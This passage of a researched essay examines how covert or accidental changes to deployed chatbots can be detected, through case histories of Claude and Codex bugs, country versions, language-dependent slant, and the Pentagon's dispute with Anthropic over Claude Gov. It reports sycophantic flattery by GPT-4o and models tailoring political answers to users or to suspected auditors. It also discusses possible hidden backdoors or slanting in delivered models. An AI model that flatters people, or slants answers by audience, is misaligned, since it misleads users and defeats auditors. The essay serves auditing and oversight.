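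The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, because a model can carry what it learns in one setting into others. A behaviour trained for one group may therefore show up outside it, which makes a covert change of this kind slightly easier to detect. A change to one group's instructions or filters wouldn't spread in this way. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it also had the habit of mentioning goblins.

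### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude reported that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first found these reports hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints persisted and became more frequent, and found three separate bugs.

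The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started mistakenly sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread work across its servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

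About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A fault that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each user sends many requests. Even if the misrouting rate stayed at 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The requests weren't independent, though. The routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered someone, it would probably answer her follow-up messages too. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague got none. To an outsider, this would look as if someone was singling out accounts, but the cause was the software that distributes requests among servers.

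The error also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but affected fewer than 0.0004%, or four in a million, on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. An auditor who sent 10,000 requests through Vertex AI would have had at most about a 4% chance of encountering it, and could have honestly reported that Sonnet 4 was fine.

The other two bugs arrived on August 25 and 26. One was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips (TPUs), and it corrupted some of Claude's output. The other was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, and it disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. According to the dates in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the wrong setting affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for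 about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight, while the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from three manufacturers and tries to keep the results equivalent across them. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

Anthropic found part of the problem quickly, announcing by August 30 that a faulty upgrade to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Willison (2025) thought this notable because complaints that a model has become worse often turn out to be unfounded. InfoQ's dates suggest that the same fault kept affecting Sonnet 4 until September 2, five days after Anthropic rolled back the upgrade for Opus 4.1.

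Anthropic explains in the postmortem that it normally checked such changes with benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups. At a rate of 0.8%, if a canary group sent 1,000 requests, about eight would have gone to the wrong server. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still finish the task.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the engineers. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company explains that it limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also meant that engineers often couldn't look at the conversations they needed to reproduce a bug.

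Records differ even on when the routing bug ended. On September 9, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the bug as resolved, with a fix already rolled out. Anthropic had deployed that fix on September 4, but FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* says the rollout was completed on September 16 on Vertex AI and September 18 on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer who complained on September 10 might have heard that the problem was over when it could still have affected her.

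### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its coding tool. Neither the company's main product figures nor its engineers' own use of Codex showed a problem, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate. Tibo (2025) reported their findings in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

The engineers began by reducing the number of possible explanations. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that outside users had. The engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove 80 more. The flags had helped the company release changes safely, but together they made it harder to work out which change had caused which effect. The engineers also improved the feedback tool so that they could trace a bad conversation to the exact machine that had produced it.

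To find out whether some users were worse off than others, OpenAI modelled how often people kept using Codex against possible causes, including the model, the program's version, the time of day, the hardware and the user's plan. It found no single large cause. Older hardware was slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. OpenAI also found a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence (in one example, from English to Korean), which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

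OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. According to Fitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the fault had been in Codex since the October 1 release and was still there when OpenAI published its findings on October 31. A security feature changed some of the settings that Codex passed to the other programs it ran, which could make those programs fall back to a different way of working without an obvious error message. Fitch says the fault appeared only in the public release builds, and only on computers set up in certain ways. He reported the cause on January 8, 2026, with measurements and instructions for reproducing it, and a fix followed the next day.

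This account comes from the user who found the fault, and the fault was in the software around the model. Still, a dedicated team with full access had already searched for a week and missed it.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had similar problems the following spring. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about six weeks of complaints to three changes.

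On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. A message in the program explained the change. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most left the setting at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug probably also used up people's usage allowances faster,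 which they reported as a separate problem.

By then, users had been complaining about the effort setting for three weeks. Anyone who attributed the new complaints to that setting would have been partly right but would have missed the bug.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as the company's tests. Anthropic's staff had also been using Claude Code themselves. Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder for engineers to reproduce. One was a staff-only test of how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

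Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Automated review may catch more of these mistakes as models improve, though this test used code already known to be faulty.

The third change came with Opus 4.7 on April 16. Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means three points on a test that the model passes half the time, detecting it takes about 4,400 attempts with each version, by the sample-size rule.

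The three changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes this partly to staff using different builds from the public.

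One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude had gone from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything she claimed, but that the symptoms she described closely match the three causes it identifies. She had a long record from before and after the changes, which most people who complain about an AI product lack.

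After StanAngeloff's post *Issue* brought the complaint to the forum Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied in detail, saying that one of the suspected changes only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and did not reduce it. He may well have been right, but hiding the reasoning left users with less to check his answer against. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic hadn't reproduced the faults at first, so its early answers could have been sincere and still left out what was wrong.

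Anthropic's final explanation didn't satisfy everyone either. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared the old reasoning to save money and was using speed as an excuse. A Reddit user said the length limit was still in the instructions after Anthropic had announced its removal. That could have an innocent cause, such as the user running an old copy of the program.

### How long the changes lasted

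| Change | Began | Noticed or traced | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | April 24, 2025 | Users complained at once; OpenAI agreed by April 27 | April 28–29, 2025 |
| Claude routing error | August 5, 2025 | Anthropic began investigating in late August | September 4–18, 2025, depending on the platform |
| Wrong setting on Claude's TPU servers | August 25, 2025 | Anthropic announced a fault in Opus 4.1 by August 30 | August 28 (Opus 4 and 4.1) and September 2, 2025 (Sonnet 4) |
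| Claude compiler fault | August 25–26, 2025 | Anthropic announced it by September 9 | Early September (Haiku 3.5) and September 12, 2025 (Opus 3) |
| Codex settings fault | October 1, 2025 | A user reported the cause on January 8, 2026 | January 9, 2026 |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | Users complained soon afterwards | April 7, 2026 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause | April 10, 2026 |
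| Length limit in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | Wider tests showed a drop by April 20 | April 20, 2026 |

The GPT-4o update reached everyone on the default model, and OpenAI undid it in about five days. The routing error began with 0.8% of one model's requests and took 44 days to clear from every platform. The Codex fault affected only certain computers and lasted 100 days. Narrower faults seem to last longer, as we would expect if they barely change the averages. But these are only eight cases, and Anthropic caught the length limit quickly because it was already investigating. The table also leaves out any fault that nobody has found, so the typical fault may last longer than these did.

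A covert change could be harder to find than any of these. In these cases, the engineers could ask a colleague what a piece of code was for and expect an honest answer. Apart from not wanting to have broken something, nobody had a reason to play down the complaints or steer the search elsewhere. If the person behind a change wanted to keep it secret, the investigators might be relying on that person for information.

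In another way, a covert change might be easier to find than the bugs were. The bugs had no purpose, and their symptoms followed no single pattern. Someone who alters a model to help an oil company wants its answers to be biased in one direction on a few subjects. An investigator who suspects this can test those subjects directly, with hundreds of answers instead of millions.

In most of these cases, developers found the causes through users' reports. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific examples allowed it to find and fix the 2026 problems. But those users could see that something was wrong, because their code didn't work or the chatbot praised a soggy cereal cafe. An answer slanted against a carbon tax can be fluent, polite and accurate in every sentence. A user who received it might have nothing to report unless she saw someone else's answer.

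## Versions for particular countries and legal regimes

If the woman who asked about the carbon tax sees someone else's answer, it may be from a friend abroad. Companies change their products from country to country, sometimes because the law requires it, so the difference between the two answers could just be one of those changes.

A country-specific version is often better cover for a covert change than an A/B test. An A/B test usually ends, and it assigns people at random, so it can't easily explain why everyone in one country has been getting answers that favour the government for a year. A national rule can explain this because it applies to the whole country, may have no end date, and may have an openly political purpose.

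### How a company makes a country version

The software first has to assign each user to a country. It can use the network address, the country on the account, the language of the question, or a setting that an employer or school has chosen. These signals can indicate different countries, so an engineer from Dubai who is visiting London and types in English could get either country's version, depending on which signal the software uses.

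Similar products can use different signals to determine a user's location. *Location, Location, Generation* tested ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. ChatGPT used whatever location an app declared for its user, down to the city, and ignored the network address. Gemini ignored the declared location and used the country of the network connection. A tester in Canada who connected through London to see British answers would have got them from Gemini, but the connection would not have changed ChatGPT's answers.

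A company can adapt a model for a particular country or legal regime in several ways. Extra training on local material alters the model's weights and can affect answers that the engineers never meant to change, as OpenAI found in the goblin case. Changing the model's written instructions is simpler. The company can also use a filter to block or replace the question or the draft answer, or it can leave a feature out.

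OpenAI did the last of these for business and education customers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), who can choose to have ChatGPT run entirely on chips inside the country. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, this option supported only an older model, GPT-5.2, and lacked image generation and some memory features. A company with offices in Dubai and London could therefore find that ChatGPT differed between the two offices for a reason that had nothing to do with politics and that OpenAI had disclosed.

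### Withholding, adding and changing the balance

Suppose a government dislikes carbon taxes. The version of a chatbot offered in that country could omit content, such as a study that a court has banned, or add content, such as a statement from the energy ministry. It could also keep every fact in the standard answer but change the balance, giving four paragraphs to the case against the tax and one sentence to the case for it.

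Refusals are the easiest change to notice, but they may not be the most common. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics, and the model returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of them. Much more often, it answered but changed the substance, dropping critical language or using phrases typical of state media. The model's visible reasoning and its final answer differed most on politically sensitive questions, so auditors can compare the two when a provider shows the reasoning.

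A tester who only counts refusals can also mistake a model's lack of information for censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which asked models about political figures, found that refusal rates depended on the language of the question. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. But some of the answers counted as refusals came from models that had no information about the person.

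### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI offered governments a customised ChatGPT for their citizens when it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). It set limits on such versions in February 2026, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026).

Some of the limits are red lines that apply wherever OpenAI's models run, including in government projects. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable persecution, mass surveillance or other severe harms. It also rules out using them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

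OpenAI makes stricter promises about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. A local version may use a different language or tone, but it must present the same facts with the same balance. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. ChatGPT must also identify anything it adds.

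Under these rules, ChatGPT could leave out the banned study if it told the user it had done so for legal reasons. It could include the ministry's statement with a label. It couldn't cut the case for the tax to one sentence just because a government preferred that.

Omissions made by a filter should be fairly easy to mark, because the filter can insert a notice whenever it removes a passage. A model trained to emphasise one side doesn't remove passages, so there is no obvious place for a notice. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI bans changes to the balance of facts instead of only requiring a label, but outsiders have to compare many whole answers to check whether it complies.

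The policy also leaves two gaps. First, the promises about balance and labelling don't clearly cover a version that a government runs for its own staff. The red lines do cover it, but a chatbot that speaks well of the ruling family isn't obviously an instrument of persecution or surveillance. Someone could argue that it manipulates people, and OpenAI would decide whether it does. Second, OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a government ordered a change and forbade the company to mention it.

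### The version for the UAE

Semafor, a news site, reported on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. One of its sources said the UAE wants the chatbot to take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Semafor distinguished this version from the global ChatGPT that people in the UAE can use.

One source's account of what a customer wants doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to it. But if OpenAI did agree, the first gap in its policy matters. The promise about the balance of facts would still cover an ordinary ChatGPT user in Abu Dhabi, but it might not cover a civil servant there using the government's version. Comparing their answers could then show a lasting political difference.

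OpenAI's business in the UAE has grown considerably since then. On November 2, 2026, Sam Altman signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. They range from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that one agreement brings OpenAI's agents into the state oil company, and that OpenAI was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round. A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid, in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), that the partnership with the government had begun early in the year.

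OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to keep the UAE happy, but that is not evidence that it has slanted anything. There seems to be no public information on whether the version Semafor described is in use or what political instructions it contains. The new agreements also involve work that OpenAI's rule about facts hardly applies to. An agent that handles permits could treat some applicants worse than others without giving anyone an unbalanced answer.

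### Estonia's version

The only pilot that OpenAI named in its localization policy is in Estonia, where schools use an app based on ChatGPT. OpenAI built the app with researchers at the University of Tartu for a national programme called AI Leap. Apolitical's *AI Leap* gives the example of a student who wants an essay about Greek gods. Regular ChatGPT writes the essay, while the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and its developers keep testing it against 19 criteria for good tutoring drawn up by Estonian educational psychologists.

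Anyone who compared this app with regular ChatGPT would find a huge difference, and almost all of it would have a public explanation. But if the app began to favour one political party, the public criteria about planning, explaining and practising would not explain the change.

Students got access in late January 2026, after Estonia changed its law to give schools a legal basis for using AI in lessons. By March, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, "now reaches" more than 20,000 Estonian students. Many more students may have signed up by then, or OpenAI may have been counting every eligible student.

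In a survey with 182 responses, students gave the app a lukewarm 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on education. The app's net promoter score, the percentage of users who would recommend it minus the percentage who are unhappy with it, was −27.5. The researchers are running a randomised trial to test whether the app helps students learn, but the November report had no results from it yet. Meanwhile, Estonia is expanding the programme across general and vocational education, as Eurydice's *AI Leap initiative* notes.

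The programme also commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which AI Leap has summarised on its website. One of the 12 risks in the assessment is "value drift", the possibility that an app controlled by a foreign supplier will pass on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. In the UAE, by contrast, the worry is that the customer will shape the answers.

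### The same model in different languages

The same model can give different political answers in different languages. So if a French speaker finds ChatGPT more left-wing in French than in English, that does not prove that OpenAI has made a special version for France.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. The models had to choose one of four answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers sent each statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and ran the questionnaire four times in each language. They compared each model only with itself, statement by statement.

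On the economic scale, where lower numbers are further left, GPT-5.2 scored −5.7 in English and −7.4 in French. GPT-3.5 moved right, from −5.7 to −0.9, and Qwen-2.5 hardly moved. Changing the language from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models, though some of those pairs had been nearly tied.

Bad translation could have caused this, so the researchers repeated the test with new machine translations. Of the 13 language differences that didn't depend on which statements were in the questionnaire, 12 remained. However, Levy Yeyati and his colleagues also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few such differences, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages.

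Language differences can also closely resemble deliberate political tailoring. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language, in a pattern that resembled public opinion and votes at the United Nations. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models it tested, including those built outside China, were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was 0.84 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.12 for Portuguese, so the Mandarin result wasn't just an effect of switching from English.

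The most likely cause is the text that models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That is only a correlation, but they also found material scripted or curated by the Chinese state in training datasets. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, it gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions. A model can therefore acquire a slant towards a government without anyone at the developer intending it.

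If ChatGPT described the UAE's rulers more favorably in Arabic than in English, that alone would be weak evidence of a special version, because the standard model might do the same.

### What a matched test must hold fixed

To find out whether a country has its own version of a model, a tester should ask the same question in the same language from that country and from another. This removes the effect of language, but the answers can still differ for other reasons.

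Web search is one reason a chatbot's answers may differ between countries. *Location, Location, Generation* measured the overlap between the websites cited in two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for questions unrelated to place, such as "best robot vacuum", Gemini's overlap was 0.23 lower between countries than between identical requests from one country. Those questions were commercial, but political sources differ too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles, found that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea. A chatbot that retrieves one country's coverage may give a different answer from one that retrieves the other's, even if both have the same weights and instructions. The tester should switch search off if the product allows it, and otherwise record the sources each answer cites.

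A model's answers can also depend on the user's account. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems, in which the researcher randomly varied the user's political identity. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, while Claude gave its view to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else. On climate change, five of the six systems held the same position for everyone. Answers about a carbon tax, which is a question of policy as well as science, could favor or oppose the tax. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises the possibility that a model also guesses who is testing it and adapts to that person.

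The tester therefore needs new accounts with the same plan, model and settings, with memory off and no personal details in the questions. She should alternate between the countries so that an update doesn't affect the results from only one of them. If she uses a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, she should stick to one provider. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) shows that the choice of VPN can change what researchers measure about the web.

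She can also ask every question in two languages. The table below uses invented rates of pro-government answers.

| Where the account is | Asked in English | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 10% | 18% |
| In the country, if only language matters | 10% | 18% |
| In the country, if it has its own version | 15% | 23% |

A tester who compared English abroad with Arabic in the country would see a gap of 8 points even without a special version. Comparing down a column removes the effect of language. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, she needs about 700 answers from each country, by the sample-size rule from the opening section.

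Something else about the country could still produce that gap, such as local search results that she couldn't switch off. She can check by adding control questions in which the government has no stake, perhaps about the politics of a distant country, and calculating

D = (political, in the country − political, abroad) − (control, in the country − control, abroad)

where each term is the rate of slanted answers. If the country affects both kinds of question equally, D is about zero. The check is expensive, because D combines random error from four groups of answers where the simple comparison combines it from two. The variance doubles, so the number of answers needed in each group doubles too, to 32 p(1 − p)/δ². If the control rates are similar, that is 1,400 answers in each of four groups, or 5,600 in all, compared with 1,400 for the simple test.

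Finally, she has to vary each location signal separately. If the software chooses the version by the country on the account and she changes only her network address, she will get the same version twice and may wrongly conclude that there is only one.

### The law as an excuse and as a standard

If a tester confirms that answers in one country favour its government, the company can reply that it follows local law. That would explain why the answers are slanted, why the slant persists and why everyone in the country gets it. The company would struggle to explain all this as an experiment.

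A company's claim that a legal order required a change is hard to check if the order is secret. The company may have to refuse to discuss such an order, but it can also refuse when it never received one. Its own staff may find the claim hard to check too. An engineer who hears that a change is "for legal reasons" may reasonably assume that she isn't allowed to see the order, though she can at least ask the legal department whether there is one.

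Most laws are public, so an auditor can check whether a regional change to a model matches the subject, date and place in the text of the law. If a court bans one study, the ban can explain why that study is missing, but not why answers on fifty other topics have changed. Nor can it explain a slant that began three months before the ruling, or one that also affects users in a neighbouring country. An auditor can't check an experiment this way unless the company tells her what it was testing.

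OpenAI's policy gives the auditor a second standard. If ChatGPT leaves something out to comply with a law and doesn't tell the user, OpenAI has broken its promise, whether or not the order was secret. If the balance of facts changes from one country to another, OpenAI can't justify the change under the policy by citing the law. The auditor still has to rule out bugs and search results as causes, but she can ask OpenAI for an explanation without proving that anyone meant to deceive users.

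The standard is a company's own promise, not a legal duty to disclose, and the company can rewrite it. It may not cover models made for government customers. It also doesn't define the right balance, so if GPT-5.2 is further left in French than in English, either language could be the one that departs from that balance. Comparing countries within one language avoids that problem, but only if somebody tests that language. As Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out, regulators, benchmarks and academic auditors focus almost entirely on English, and users can't object to differences they don't see.

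## Versions for particular customers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The woman who asked about the carbon tax might also ask her question at work, where her employer has bought its own version of the chatbot. That version can differ from the public one in almost every part, and nobody outside the company is allowed to use it.

The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, used a special version of Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 it claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter that version, and two federal courts have ruled on the dispute that followed. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had altered anything, but the court papers show in unusual detail how a vendor and a customer argue over a change that neither can rule out.

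### What a customer can have changed

A customer can pay the vendor for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on the customer's own examples, such as several thousand letters that an insurer's staff wrote to policyholders. The insurer then has weights that nobody else uses. As with country versions, the extra training can also affect the model's answers on subjects that aren't in the letters.

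The vendor can also relax or add safeguards. A security firm may need a model that will analyse malicious code, while a school may want one that refuses more requests than the public version.

Many businesses want a model version that stays the same because they have tested their own software with it. They can *pin* a version, such as one of OpenAI's snapshots, and keep using it until they choose to switch or the vendor retires it. But pinning keeps only the model the same, and the vendor can still change the software around it, as OpenAI did when it fixed its image-encoding bug.

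The model can also run on separate servers, which may belong to the vendor, a cloud company or the customer. Whose servers they are largely decides who controls updates. On its own servers, a vendor can usually replace a filter or an instruction at any time. If the customer or a contractor runs the servers, the vendor may have to hand over a new version and wait for someone to test and install it.

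### A version with only one customer

Suppose the woman works for a consulting firm that has a fine-tuned version of the model, and she finds that 15% of its answers about carbon taxes are slanted. The tests in the earlier sections compare her answers with those of someone who should be getting the same product. Her colleagues use the same version, so their answers will be slanted just as often. People outside the firm use the public model, which is supposed to be different.

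If the public model gives slanted answers 10% of the time, she has found a real difference, but it could easily have an innocent cause. The firm may have fine-tuned its model on its own old reports, and perhaps it wrote many of those for oil companies. To rule that out, she would need a second model, fine-tuned on the same reports by someone she trusts.

The firm's best baseline is a record of the model's earlier answers. If it asked the new version 700 carbon-tax questions on the day it arrived and kept the answers, it can ask them again a year later and detect a rise from 10% to 15%. If it kept no answers and the vendor has retired the old version, it can't create a baseline afterwards. The firm also has to guess in advance which subjects will matter.

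Having few users makes the problem worse. Say the firm has 200 staff who each send ten requests a day, and a change affects 0.2% of answers. That makes four altered answers a day, so each person gets one about every 50 working days. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of their accidental faults because many unconnected users complained. In this case the vendor would hear from only one customer, and might reasonably suspect that the customer's own instructions had caused the fault.

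### Claude Gov

The Pentagon's version of Claude is called Claude Gov. Most public information about it comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov models through other companies' platforms in March 2025.

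| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes step in | Records a risk score for prompts but can't step in or affect the model |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |
| Uses banned throughout | Those in the standard policy | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
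| New versions | Anthropic decides | The Pentagon tests and approves each one |

Anthropic can't see the risk scores or the prompts. Its two remaining bans were purely contractual, because it had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

This isolation protects the Pentagon's secrets, but it also stops Anthropic from checking a complaint. Privacy rules already limit which commercial Claude conversations Anthropic's engineers can read. If a military analyst reported that Claude Gov had become evasive, the engineers would have no conversations to search unless the Pentagon shared some.

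### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, so the safeguards meant for the public applied. Because the CDC studies dangerous diseases, it probably asks many questions that a chatbot should decline to answer for a stranger.

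Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought anyone had added the limits maliciously, or even carelessly. Government lawyers nevertheless repeatedly raised the incident in their briefs.

The CDC couldn't have determined from the refusals alone whether Anthropic was obstructing it or had simply given it the wrong version. But because the CDC was using the commercial model, it could have found out by having anyone with similar access send the same prompts and see whether Claude refused them too. A Claude Gov user who gets a strange refusal can't check it this way, because the public can't use that model.

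### What the Pentagon claimed

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3.

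Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, made the technical case for it in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. The memo also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. According to Michael, the Pentagon would be operating a "black box", a system whose inner workings it couldn't read and which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

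In a declaration of March 17, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model to suit its own moral and political judgments before delivering it.

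Judge Lin counted this shift against the government, as a sign that it was looking for reasons after the decision. That seems fair as a judgment about motive, but the later claim is technically stronger. A vendor that alters a model before delivering it doesn't need access to the running model, as it would to switch it off.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The two executives said that Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, they said, the model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.

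To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that replaces it completely. It can't send a small update, as the maker of an ordinary program might. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then run security tests and evaluations before anyone can use the new model. The testers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

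This is a good answer to the fear that a model could be switched off in mid-operation. It only partly answers the fear that an altered model could be delivered, because the tests have to be good enough to find the alteration.

### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation unlawful. According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers who reviewed the decision, she entered final judgment and vacated the designation.

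Two of her findings bear on covert changes. The first is that Anthropic "undisputedly" has no backdoor access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system. In court, "undisputedly" means that the other side offered no evidence against the claim. The supporting evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, and the finding doesn't mean that an independent engineer had inspected the Pentagon's servers. Still, the government had good reason to contest the claim, and it had people with access to those servers, so its silence is fairly strong evidence.

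The other finding, which the government also conceded, is that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other black-box AI model. This does not establish how risky such models are in general. Judge Lin accepted that many of the Pentagon's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, but she thought this gave the government no particular reason to suspect Anthropic.

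She gave considerable weight to testing. The Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it plans to use it for, and the government offered no evidence that such tests would miss a vulnerability. The government had also announced an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and it didn't claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. It agreed that it controls when it installs future models.

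Without its technical claims, the government could argue only that it couldn't rely on Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, given the company's hostile public statements. Judge Lin replied that a supplier doesn't become a potential saboteur by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. She also pointed out that the government hadn't acted as if it feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, and agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time.

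### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation, and it upheld it 2–1 on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

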